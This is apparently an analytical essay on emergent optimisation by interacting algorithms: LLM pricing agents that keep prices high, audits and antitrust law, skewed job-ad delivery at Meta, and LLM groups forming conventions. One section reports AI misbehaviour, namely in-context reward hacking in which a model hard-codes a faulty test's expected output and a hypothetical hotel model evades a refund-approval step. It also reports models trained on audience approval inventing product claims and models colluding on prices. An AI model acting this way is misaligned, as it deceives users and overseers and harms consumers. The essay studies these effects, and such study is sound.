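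The models' notes offer a partial explanation. Fish and her co-authors found that 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, and 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, they reset the simulation to an earlier period, replaced a model's notes with a warning against price wars and ran it again. The model then charged substantially more. This is good evidence that the warnings can raise prices, but so few sentences mentioned price wars that they may account for little of the original effect.

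The sellers also tended to respond to low prices with low prices, and to high prices with high ones, for several periods. Because the models chose these prices themselves, the pattern is weaker evidence of punishment than a response to a forced price cut would be.

A Q-learning seller starts with no knowledge of markets, but a language model has learned from large amounts of human writing, some of it presumably about price wars. Part of the reason for the high prices may therefore be inside each seller, and an investigator could find it by reading a single seller's notes. Fish and colleagues consider it an open question what in the models' training makes them avoid price wars.

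The finding does not seem to be specific to GPT-4. Fish and colleagues obtained similar results with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, and also when the two firms used different pricing programs. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models that sold several products divided the markets between themselves. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) adds an outer loop that repeatedly rewrites the sellers' shared instruction based on how they compete. The sellers still communicate only through prices, but the shared instruction makes them less independent than the sellers in the earlier experiments.

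### Testing a seller's regret

An auditor may be unable to read a pricing program or force it to cut its price. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a test that uses a seller's own price data. For each price the seller charged, the auditor estimates how much more the seller would have earned by charging a different price throughout the periods when it used that one, assuming its rivals' prices stayed the same. The seller's average missed gain is its *calibrated regret*.

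Suppose an umbrella seller pays $4 per umbrella. Over 100 days, it charged $10 on 50 days and $7 on the other 50, and its only rival always charged the same price as it did. The table gives the daily profit each price would have brought.

| Price | Daily profit on the $10 days | Daily profit on the $7 days | Average if charged every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | $190 | $140 | $165 |
| $7 | $270 | $150 | $210 |
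| $8 | $340 | $100 | $220 |
| $9 | $400 | $25 | $212.50 |
| $10 | $300 | $0 | $150 |

The seller earned $300 a day on the half of days when it charged $10 and $150 a day on the other half, when it charged $7, for an average of $225. No single price would have earned more, so a test based only on the best single price would find no regret. But the seller could have earned $400 on the $10 days by charging $9 instead. It had no better option on the $7 days. Its calibrated regret is therefore $100 on half the days, an average of $50 a day, and it would fail a test of calibrated regret if the authorities allowed only $10 a day.

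High prices show up as regret because a seller can usually earn more in the short term by undercutting a rival who also charges a high price. If both sellers have almost no calibrated regret, their average price must be close to the competitive level. Each simulated seller that charged 1.78 could have earned about 10% more in that period by charging 1.62, so a sufficiently strict audit would fail them without determining whether their price wars are punishments.

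To fill in such a table, the auditor needs to know how many umbrellas the seller would have sold at $9. The original test therefore requires a program to try every price occasionally. Hartline, Long and Zhang show that a firm can adapt any good algorithm to collect this data at a small cost. A seller with low regret then passes, and one whose apparent regret is at least twice the permitted level very probably fails. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removes the requirement to try every price. Its test uses the highest regret consistent with the data.

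The test can still miss high prices. Hartline, Wang and Zhang show that a seller can pass by pretending to have higher costs. If the umbrella seller charged $10 every day and convinced the auditor that each umbrella cost it $8, its apparent profit would be $100 a day at $10 and $80 at $9, so the auditor would find no regret.

Auditing only one seller can also miss the problem. In the map example, the shop that learned to charge $9.50 has no regret, because no other price would earn more against a rival who tosses a coin. Only the other shop has regret, because it could have sold a map for $9 every day. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues therefore stress that competitive prices are guaranteed only if both sellers have low regret.

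A seller can also fail the test without doing anything to keep prices high, because charging too little causes regret too. The audit is therefore better suited to certifying programs as safe than to proving collusion.

### Laws that look for an agreement

Competition law focuses much more on how firms arrive at high prices than on the prices themselves. In the United States, as *Learning to Charge More* explains, coordinating without communicating is generally legal, whether firms or programs do it. According to Clark and Ershov, authorities have concentrated on communication because high prices can have innocent causes and because, when people coordinate silently, their pricing rules exist only in their heads.

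Algorithms have already featured in conventional cases, in which software carried out an agreement that people had made. According to PYMNTS's *Between Efficiency and Illegality*, David Topkins pleaded guilty in 2015 to using pricing algorithms to coordinate the prices of posters sold online. More recent lawsuits concern rivals who use the same pricing service. Fisher (2025) describes claims that landlords, hotels and health insurers gave such services private data and accepted their recommendations. The plaintiffs argue that each firm's arrangement with the service is part of a wider conspiracy.

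State laws have also focused on shared software. California's Assembly Bill 325, which took effect in January 2026, covers pricing algorithms that two or more people use and that draw on competitors' data. Firms may not use or distribute such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coerce others into adopting its recommendations. The law also makes it easier for plaintiffs to get such a case past its first stage. New York's law, which took effect in December 2025, applies only to rented housing and prohibits landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the advice of software that combines data from several landlords. A separate New York law requires many businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price, but it does not address coordination between sellers.

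Neither state's law clearly covers two firms whose separate programs learn from public prices. A Senate bill from January 2024, the Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, would not fully cover this case either. Its summary, as quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (2024), focuses on algorithms that use competitors' non-public data, although the bill would also create an audit tool for law enforcement.

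Some researchers would let authorities test the pricing programs. *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) argues that courts could use technical or economic tests to identify harmful algorithms and order firms to avoid them, without controlling prices directly. Clark and Ershov suggest testing each program in a simulated market before a firm uses it, and flagging any that punishes price cuts. But a rule against punishment would not catch the coin-tossing map seller, and it might be hard to apply to Q-learning sellers whose price wars also follow price rises.

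The result of such a test also depends on the opponent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran each of their trained sellers against nine simple programs. The sellers' prices averaged about 16% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, compared with 67% against the partners they had trained with. A court that tested one of the trained sellers without its training partners would probably conclude it was harmless.

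## Online job advertising: a skewed audience that nobody requested

Competition between sellers can also affect people who buy nothing from them. In online advertising, a clothes shop that bids heavily for women's attention can cause an employer's job advert to reach a larger share of men, even if the employer asked for an audience of both sexes and the shop has no interest in who applies for jobs.

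### How an advert reaches a viewer

An advertiser on a platform such as Facebook supplies text, a picture and a link, chooses a target group, and sets a budget. Each time the platform has space to show someone an advert, it holds an auction among all the adverts targeting that person. The platform usually bids on the advertiser's behalf.

The highest bid does not always win. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Facebook's owner, Meta, uses to rank adverts:

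total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction of how likely this person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click the link. The quality score is a rating of the advert itself.

Suppose an employer bids 50 cents a click, and the platform predicts that 2% of men and 2.4% of women will click on its advert. Leaving aside the quality scores, the advert is worth 1 cent per view for a man and 1.2 cents for a woman. A clothes shop bids $1 a click, with predicted rates of 0.5% for men and 1.5% for women, so its advert is worth 0.5 cents for a man and 1.5 cents for a woman. The employer wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman, even though women are more likely to click on its advert.

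The employer and the shop both want clicks for their money, and the platform picks the advert with the highest total value. None of these written objectives mentions an audience of men. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025)) 

points out that an advert's audience therefore reflects the platform's predictions as well as the advertiser's choice of target group.

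### A science advert that men saw more often

*Algorithmic Bias?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2019) studied an advert for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics that ran on Facebook in 191 countries. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Algorithms overview presentation Fall 2017* (2017), the advert targeted men and women aged 18 to 65, and at least 5,000 people saw it in each country. Over 20% more men than women saw it. Women who saw it were more likely than men to click on it, so a lack of interest among women does not explain the gap.

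Lambrecht and Tucker attribute the gap to other advertisers, who value younger women's attention more and so drive up its price. The working-paper version of *Algorithmic Bias?* supports this with separate price data from around the world. Showing adverts to women cost more on average, and the premium was especially large in the age group where the advert's audience was most skewed. Data from an online retailer suggest that advertisers pay this premium because it is profitable, as paying more for women's clicks may maximise the retailer's profit.

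The prices on Facebook itself look like weaker evidence. Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men* reports that clicks from both sexes cost around 12 cents, and that women's clicks cost a tiny fraction of a cent more. But this average covers only the auctions that the advert won. If the advert lost the auctions for the women who were most expensive to reach, the average would not include their prices.

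The researchers repeated the test on other platforms, and Marginal Revolution's *They modeled this* (2021) quotes some of the results. On Google, men saw the advert about 38,000 times and women about 29,000 times. On Twitter, a thousand views cost about 60 cents for men and 70 cents for women, yet women saw the advert 66,000 times and men 52,000 times. A higher price for showing adverts to women therefore does not always produce a mostly male audience.

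### Changing the budget and the picture

In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) investigated Facebook's system by buying adverts as ordinary customers. They spent over $8,500 and varied one feature at a time while holding the targeting fixed.

When the same advert ran with daily budgets between $1 and $50, the audience ranged from over 55% men at very low budgets to under 45% men at high ones. This fits the price explanation, because an advertiser with little to spend is more likely to lose the auctions for expensive viewers.

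The researchers then kept the budget fixed and compared an advert for bodybuilding with one for cosmetics. With a blank picture and no text, the bodybuilding advert's audience was 48% male and the cosmetics advert's was 40% male, a difference that came from the links alone. Adding a headline and text changed these figures little. Once the researchers added pictures, the bodybuilding advert's audience was over 75% men and the cosmetics advert's was over 90% women.

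To test whether viewers' reactions caused the skew, the researchers made some pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but software could still read the image. When the ads targeted all American adults, the audience was about 60% men for hidden pictures of stereotypically male interests and about 45% men for hidden pictures of stereotypically female interests, much the same as for the visible versions. Facebook was almost certainly classifying the pictures automatically and using the result to choose the audience.

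Ali and colleagues also advertised eleven kinds of job. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs. All the job adverts ran at the same time, with the same budget and target group, and so faced the same rivals. Rival bidding alone therefore cannot explain why their audiences differed so much. The researchers caution that they measured only their own adverts, not job adverts in general.

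For *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with a state agency that used Google Search to advertise help for small businesses. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally, but its adverts in 2024 went disproportionately to users whom Google had labelled male. Besides competition and predicted relevance, Corpus and Koenecke name a third possible cause, that some groups respond more often than others. In that case, even a perfectly accurate prediction would skew the audience, and an equal audience would produce fewer responses.

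### Whether the market restores the skew

For a single advert, the skew looks like a side effect of buying cheap views. If men's attention became more expensive than women's, a program that buys the cheapest clicks would show the advert to more women, and nothing in its objective would make it restore the share of men. The budget experiment also suggests that the skew is a side effect. If Facebook were trying to keep the audience male, we would expect it to offset the effect of a larger budget, but it did not.

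Ali and colleagues also ran something close to a disturbance test. They let the bodybuilding and cosmetics adverts run for six and a half hours, then swapped their pictures. Within an hour, the proportions of men and women seeing each advert had almost completely reversed, although neither men nor women had significantly changed how often they clicked. The system had restored the match between each picture and its predicted audience. It was steering, but towards the platform's written objective of showing people adverts they are likely to respond to.

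The case for hidden optimisation is stronger if the system under test is the whole market. Suppose one large retailer stops bidding for women. Showing adverts to women becomes cheaper for a while, and the employer's advert reaches more of them. Other retailers then notice the lower price and spend more, until the price rises again and the employer's audience is once more mostly male. The market would have restored the skew through the bidders' responses, much as shoppers even out checkout lines after a till closes, without any bidder wanting men to see more job adverts.

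None of these studies tested whether other retailers would replace those removed from the auction, because outsiders cannot remove a bidder. A platform could test this by excluding some retailers for a week. If others took their place, persuading one retailer to bid less to reach women would have no lasting effect on the skew.

### Two fair advertisers and an unfair result

Checking that every advertiser bids fairly is not enough to prevent such skews, as Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved in *Fairness Under Composition*. They use a definition called *individual fairness*, which gives each pair of people a distance between 0 and 1 according to how much they differ in ways relevant to a task. A rule is fair if no two people's chances of an outcome differ by more than the distance between them.

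Suppose Ann and Ben are equally qualified for a job, so their distance for the job advert is 0. The employer bids for each of them 80% of the time. Ann is much more likely than Ben to want groceries delivered, and their distance for that task is 0.4. A grocer bids for Ann 50% of the time and for Ben 10% of the time. Both advertisers are fair, since the employer treats Ann and Ben alike and the grocer's rates differ by 0.4, which is no more than their distance for that task.

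There is one space for an advert, and the grocer wins whenever both bid. The job advert therefore appears only if the employer bids and the grocer does not:

Ann: (1 − 0.5) × 0.8 = 0.40

Ben: (1 − 0.1) × 0.8 = 0.72

Ben is almost twice as likely as Ann to see an advert for a job they are equally qualified to do. An auditor who examined the employer and the grocer separately would approve both.

Changing the tie-breaking rule does not solve the problem in general. Dwork and Ilvento proved that for any such rule, and any two tasks for which people differ in relevant ways, some pair of individually fair advertisers will produce an unfair result. Fairness, like some other properties, is therefore not *composable*, meaning that a system built from fair parts may be unfair. Some pairs do produce a fair result, as would happen here if the grocer bid for Ann and Ben equally often. A designer can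 also sometimes combine parts that look unfair into a fair system.

The theorem describes the mechanism that Lambrecht and Tucker proposed better than the one that Ali and colleagues found. When a platform's own software classifies a picture of bodybuilding as being for men, an investigator with access to that software could find the cause in a single part of the system.

Dwork and Ilvento propose choosing an advertiser at random, then letting that advertiser decide whether to show its advert. If a fair coin decided between the employer and the grocer, Ann and Ben would each see the job advert 40% of the time. This would lower Ben's chance to Ann's without raising hers, and would leave the space empty 35% of the time for Ann and 55% for Ben. Choosing the employer 90% of the time would give both of them a 72% chance of seeing the job advert, but it would nearly shut out the grocer.

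### The settlement with Meta

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta over its housing adverts and settled almost immediately. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse describes the suit as the federal government's first challenge to algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. The settlement did not cover job adverts.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the most that the Act allowed. It also had to:

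- stop using a tool for housing adverts that found people similar to those an advertiser already had in mind
- withhold targeting options that directly describe or relate to characteristics protected by the Act, such as race and sex
- build a Variance Reduction System to correct skews in delivery

The correction system compares each group's share of the views of a housing advert with its share of the views of all adverts, from any advertiser, that the target audience saw over the previous 30 days. The "variance" is half the sum of the absolute differences between these shares, not the statistical quantity of that name. If women account for 55% of the target audience's usual views but 40% of the views of a housing advert, the differences are 15 percentage points for women and 15 for men, so the variance is 15%. To remove the skew, Meta would have to move 15% of the advert's views from men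 to women.

While an advert runs, the system repeatedly measures the variance and multiplies the advertiser's bid to raise or lower its chance of winning. A trained model chooses whether to raise or lower the bid, based on the latest measurement and a numerical summary of the viewer that does not include the viewer's sex or race. To measure the variance, Meta uses the sex that users report and estimates their race from surnames and postcodes. The system added a component with the written objective of balancing the audience, which had previously been nobody's objective.

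The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* gives the targets the parties agreed in January 2023. By the end of that year, the variance had to be at most 10% for 91.7% of housing adverts when measured by sex, and for 81.0% when measured by estimated race.

Imana and colleagues point out that a platform could meet such targets without helping many people. The measure counts views, so an advert that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times would count as perfectly balanced. The targets also give small and large adverts equal weight. In a sample of political adverts, which the researchers used as a stand-in, the largest 19% received about 79% of all views. A platform could therefore reach the 81% target by correcting only the smaller adverts, leaving most views uncorrected. The researchers do not claim that Meta did this.

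To test the system itself, the researchers ran 36 pairs of identical adverts and labelled one advert in each pair as a housing advert, which switched the correction on. In the 18 pairs used to measure race, the variance was always above 10% without the correction and always below 10% with it. The skew by sex was usually small even without the correction. These results probably make the system look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers could not see Meta's target shares and estimated them from the average audience of the corrected adverts.

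With the correction, adverts reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each thousand people rose by 12.02%. In four of the six pairs that the researchers examined more closely, both groups being compared saw the advert less, as Ben did when the coin lowered his chance to Ann's.

Meta has voluntarily extended the system to adverts for jobs and credit, but it seemed to do much less for those. When Imana and colleagues labelled an advert for a hair product as a housing advert, about 43–44% of its audience was Black. With a job or credit label the figure was 55–60%, close to the 60–65% without any correction, and the variance stayed above 10%. They tested only one advert with different labels, on three audiences.

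A simpler method did better in their experiments. They divided each $20 budget equally among four campaigns, aimed separately at Black women, Black men, white women and white men. This generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost per person. American employers cannot do this because platforms do not let them target job adverts by sex or race, but Meta could. Corpus and Koenecke had to adapt the method for the small-business campaign because Google offers advertisers no way to target users whose sex it cannot infer, and a plain split between men and women would have left those users out. The adapted method reduced the skew without excluding them.

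The settlement provided for court oversight until 27 June 2026. Guidehouse, a reviewer paid by Meta and approved by the Justice Department, had issued five reports by the end of 2024, but it worked from totals Meta supplied and ran no test adverts of its own. In a paper published in June 2026, Corpus and Koenecke describe the correction system as in use. Unless the court extended its order, Meta is no longer bound by the settlement's targets.

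## Language models under feedback and competition

The platforms that place job adverts keep updating their predictions as clicks come in. A language model can read about results and respond to them without being updated, so it can optimise a measure long after its training has finished. Further problems arise when developers train models on what an audience prefers, or when many copies of one model respond to each other.

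### Optimisation without training

Training sets a language model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to a given text. The weights usually stay fixed while people use the model. But its replies also depend on its context, the text it is given, which may include its earlier outputs and reports of their effects on the world. The model can take these reports into account in its next output. Over many rounds, it can improve its score much as a learning algorithm would, even though its weights stay fixed.

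*COBALT* (2026), a paper about models that write code over several attempts, describes a harmful version of this called *in-context reward hacking*. A model exploits vague or faulty feedback while in use and drifts from the behaviour its training encouraged. The paper credits the idea to 2024 work by McKee-Reid and colleagues and by Pan and colleagues.

Pan and colleagues distinguished two routes, refining outputs and refining policy. Suppose a hotel has a language model answer complaints and shows it each guest's rating before it writes the next reply. The model might refine its output by reusing phrases from the replies that guests rated highly. If guests like promises, it will promise more and more in its apologies. It might instead refine its policy, meaning how it does the task. If the refund tool returns an error asking for a manager's approval, the model could start issuing vouchers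 through another tool that doesn't require approval. Either change could happen even though the hotel asked only for satisfied guests and nobody changed the model's weights.

*COBALT* tested for the problem in coding by giving models some incorrect test cases. The models could edit their programs but not the tests. Even the latest models often changed their code to fit the faulty feedback. Suppose a model writes a program that averages two numbers, and a faulty test expects the average of 2 and 4 to be 4. The first version is correct but fails the test, so the model adds a line that returns 4 whenever the inputs are 2 and 4, and the program passes.

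A tester who asks for only one answer would see the first version and find nothing wrong. To catch the problem, the tester has to run the whole loop, with realistic feedback and enough rounds for the model to react. The tester can also change the value the faulty test expects, for example to 7. If the model then changes its extra line to return 7, it is optimising for passing the tests rather than for correct averages.

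This example has only one optimising process. The model's written objective is to produce a program that matches a description, while the tests only return results. The hotel is closer to a system of interacting optimisers, because guests may learn that angrier complaints get them bigger vouchers.

### Training on what audiences prefer

A developer can also use an audience's reactions to change the model itself. El and Zou (2025) simulated this in *Moloch's Bargain* for three kinds of competition. A model wrote sales pitches from descriptions of electronic goods on Amazon, campaign statements from the biographies of real candidates, or social media posts from news articles. They used 1,024 items of each kind for training and another 1,024 for testing.

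The audience consisted of 20 characters, all played by the language model GPT-4o mini. Each character read two messages about the same item, gave its thoughts and chose one. El and Zou then trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in two ways:

- *Rejection fine-tuning* discards the message that the majority rejected and trains the model to produce the winning message, along with the reasoning that led to it.
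- *Text feedback* does the same but also trains the model to predict what each member of the audience thought of the two messages.

The model's instructions were to be persuasive but stay faithful to its source. The training step had the narrower objective of making winning messages more likely, and the simulated customers' objective was to choose the product their character would buy. None of these objectives called for false claims, but only the model's instructions discouraged them, and the training step did not check whether the model had obeyed. Customers read only the pitches, so they could not tell when the model had invented something. For example, one trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone.

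The paper's abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. In elections, a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

Only the social media figures all come from the same trained model. The sales figures combine Llama's gain from rejection fine-tuning with its increase in deception from text feedback, and the election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. The table uses the text feedback results and pairs each gain with the other figures for the same trained model. The gain is how many percentage points above 50% the trained model scored against its untrained version. The other columns give the percentage of messages with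 each problem before and after training.

| Setting | Model | Gain | Misrepresentation (sales) or disinformation | Populism (elections) or harmful encouragement (social media) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9 → 1.3 | Not measured |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3 → 2.6 | Not measured |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7 → 7.2 | 26.7 → 29.9 |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1 → 6.4 | 23.0 → 25.0 |
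| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7 → 4.8 | 1.6 → 1.9 |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8 → 5.5 | 1.0 → 1.4 |

Most of the problems became more common. However, Llama's social media posts gained engagement while containing less disinformation, so greater success does not always require more false claims.

Some of the increases are also tiny. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three extra pitches in every thousand. El and Zou ran another model, GPT-4o, three times to detect problems. In two runs, it flagged the same share of pitches, 2.54%, from the untrained and the trained Llama, so the whole increase comes from the remaining run. The evidence on Qwen's social media posts is much firmer. The share with disinformation was between 1.56% and 1.76% in every run before training, and between 4.69% and 4.89% afterwards.

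The labels are broader than what the detector looked for. It counted a message as disinformation if the message contained a number that was not in the source, such as 80 deaths in a bombing when the article reported at least 78. It counted a campaign statement as populist if the statement used charged phrases like "take back". People who checked a sample of 100 messages mostly agreed with the detector, but it had missed four of the ten they judged to encourage harm.

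### Simulated customers and real ones

The shoppers in the audience were unusual characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. The same model played them all, so their choices may also reflect that model's preferences about writing.

El and Zou therefore repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again beat their untrained versions. On average, misrepresentation in sales rose by 18.0% and populism by 19.3%, but disinformation in elections did not change and harmful encouragement fell by 5.7%. Some of the original harms thus depended on who was in the audience.

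El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on people. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated result. This is good evidence that the pitches had become more persuasive, but the significance calculation treats the 925 choices as independent even though they came from 38 people judging 49 pairs of pitches. The test did not measure whether false claims caused the improvement. Real buyers may also know something about a product, read reviews or return it, and El and Zou acknowledge that such knowledge could put sellers who invent claims at a disadvantage.

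The simulations contain less competition than the paper's warning of a "race to the bottom" suggests. During training, both messages in a contest came from the same model, so no rival firm learned to respond. By contrast, when language models set prices against each other, each seller reacts to the other. El and Zou's experiment shows how selection by an audience can change one seller, but not whether competition would push an honest seller to copy a dishonest one.

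The system as a whole steered towards approval, the written objective of the training step. False claims could have been a means to approval or a side effect of a more vivid style. To find out, a researcher could remove every message with an invented number from the training data and see whether other kinds of exaggeration replaced the invented numbers. El and Zou propose using detectors during training in this way, but leave it to future work and warn that no set of detectors will catch every problem.

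### Agreeing on a word

An audience judged the models' messages in El and Zou's simulations, but in a *naming game* the models respond only to each other. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran such games in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, usually with groups of 24 agents, all copies of the same model. At each step, the program picks two agents at random and each chooses a letter from a list. Both agents gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't.

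Each agent receives a record of its last five meetings, including both players' choices and its own score. Its written objective is to maximise its own points. The instructions describe a two-player game and do not mention a group, so no agent has the goal of making everyone choose the same letter.

The groups reached agreement anyway. With ten letters to choose from, three of the four models tested settled on a single letter within about 15 rounds. Each round has as many meetings as there are agents. Llama 2, the oldest of the four, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed.

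All the letters earn the same points, but when the only choices were Q and M, groups of every model favoured M, even though single agents with no history showed no significant preference. For example, Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in its first meeting, which is consistent with chance.

The preference appeared only once agents had a history. When a Llama 3.1 agent had failed to match twice, first choosing M against Q and then Q against M, it chose M next 84.8% of the time. After the opposite history (Q against M, then M against Q), it chose Q only 45.1% of the time, though the two rates would be equal if the model treated the letters alike. By the third meeting, agents were choosing M about 56% of the time overall. Later agents therefore encountered M more often and had more successes with it, which made them still more likely to choose it.

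*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same team, tested four models on eleven pairs of words. Interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents already had, and sometimes created or reversed one. Single Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Larger groups were generally more predictable. Above a certain size, groups of a given model that reached agreement always settled on the same word from a pair, though this size ranged from two agents to about 10,000.

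The researchers simulated such large groups using a table of how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible history, instead of running thousands of live models. With two words and a memory of five meetings, there are 1,365 possible histories. The program drew each agent's choices from this table, and its results closely matched those of live models in smaller groups.

To predict which word a group of such agents will settle on, an inspector of a single agent would need to test it with every possible history, which reveals the uneven reactions. Testing it only with an empty memory would not reveal the group's preference for M. Testing every history is feasible for two words and five meetings, but not for agents that exchange long messages.

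### How many agents it takes to change the word

Once a group had agreed on a letter, Flint Ashery and colleagues added committed agents, which always chose the other letter and were not optimising anything. The group ended up in a mixed state when the number of committed agents was below a critical value, and everyone switched to the other letter when it was above that value.

The critical share of committed agents ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter the group had started with. In an earlier experiment with people, the tipping point was 25%. Overturning an agreement on M, the favoured letter, took more committed agents than overturning one on Q. The 2% and 67% figures are not directly comparable, because group size and memory also differed. A single committed agent was enough in groups of 48 Llama 3 agents with a memory of three meetings, whereas the 67% figure comes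 from groups of 24 Llama 2 agents with a memory of five.

Groups of Llama 3.1 agents drifted away from Q and settled on M without a push, even after the researchers had filled every agent's memory with successful meetings on Q.

### Whether the models already knew the game

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the models may just be reproducing text from their training data. They showed the game's rules to 14 models and asked what the rules resembled. Most identified a coordination game and correctly answered that the best move after a match is to repeat it. Fewer, though still many, predicted that the game would end in general agreement. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation's code reduces an agent's list of words to the last one that matched, which makes further matches on that word more likely.

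In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli defend the code as a standard part of the naming game. They also asked the models whether they were playing against one opponent or a population, and the models always answered one opponent. If each agent had kept using its first successful letter, as the models recommended, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group would never have agreed.

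The reply is convincing about the choice of letter. Knowledge of coordination games might explain why agents repeat a successful choice, but not why they prefer M to Q, or why Llama 3.1 abandons an agreement that already earns every agent full points. The reply is less convincing about agreement itself, since the models could have learned from their training data to adapt to a partner. This matters less to an investigator of hidden optimisation than to a social scientist who wants to use the models as stand-ins for people, because a group that restores an agreement does so regardless of where its members learned to adapt.

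### Groups of a thousand

Another experiment removed the points and the memory. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia gave each agent one of two meaningless opinions, with equal numbers holding each. The program then picked one agent at a time, showed it a list of everyone else's opinions and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents' only written objective was to answer that question, and nothing in the instructions favoured the majority.

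Most models followed the majority anyway. The researchers describe how strongly they did so with a single number, the *majority force* β. If m is the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, the chance that an agent picks the first opinion is about

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh is a function that rises in an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. Suppose 60% of a group holds the first opinion, so m is 0.2. With β = 1, an agent picks that opinion 59.9% of the time, and the majority slowly shrinks. With β = 3, the agent picks it 76.9% of the time, and the majority grows. A lasting majority therefore needs a β above 1. For everyone to agree within a reasonable time, β has to exceed roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

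In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. For most models, β fell as the group grew, which limited the size of group that could agree to about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size tested. All these models date from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4 Turbo's time to agreement at 1,000 agents comes from a single run.

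Larger groups found it harder to agree in this experiment, whereas in the naming game they usually agreed and became more predictable. This is probably because of what each agent sees. In the naming game, an agent sees its last few meetings, however large the group is. In this experiment, an agent in a larger group sees a longer list of opinions, and most models followed the majority less closely when the list was long.

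The researchers also randomly swapped the names of the two opinions to remove any preference for one of them. Without this step, models strongly preferred "yes" to "no". The experiment therefore shows whether a group can agree, but not which option it would favour.

De Marzo told ScienceAlert that well-behaved agents can settle into a harmful state "purely through conformity" (Öz, 2026, *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*). The experiment makes this plausible but did not test it, because neither opinion was harmful and no agent had a reason to resist. De Marzo also cautioned that the results do not show that agents can work together on complex tasks.

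In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people and language models talked in pairs for 40 rounds and gradually settled on a shared description. People were less willing to adopt wording from partners they believed were AI, but this reluctance weakened when agents made up a large share of the group.

### Whether a convention is a goal

A convention consists of agreement and the particular choice agreed on. The naming game's scoring explains the agreement. Suppose 15 of 24 agents always say M and 9 always say Q. An agent that switches from Q to M matches 15 of the others instead of 8, and the number of matching pairs in the whole group also rises by seven, from 141 to 148. The number of matching pairs is therefore a potential function, like the one that drivers jointly minimise. It reaches its maximum of 276 when everyone agrees.

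Real agents see only a few meetings and do not always make the best move, so the potential only roughly predicts their behaviour. The potential has the same value whether agents agree on Q or on M, so the points cannot explain why groups favour M. That preference comes from the models' uneven reactions to their histories.

The disturbance test also separates the two parts. A group that restores agreement but may settle on either option is steering towards agreement alone. The Llama 3.1 groups did more, because they moved from complete agreement on Q to agreement on M without outside pressure. No agent's written objective included either outcome, so both are hidden optimisation.

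"Goal" is still too strong a word for either. An observer who knows that a Llama 3.1 group tends towards M can predict that it will abandon Q, but little else. A few stubborn agents can overturn some conventions, and the group has no way to detect those agents or work around them.

A group's preference can depend on which model its agents use. When Flint and colleagues offered the words "her" and "his", groups of Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 settled on "his". The rules and the points were the same for all four, and single agents of each model had started with nearly identical preferences.

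## The OpenAI agents of July 2026: a collective project among isolated agents

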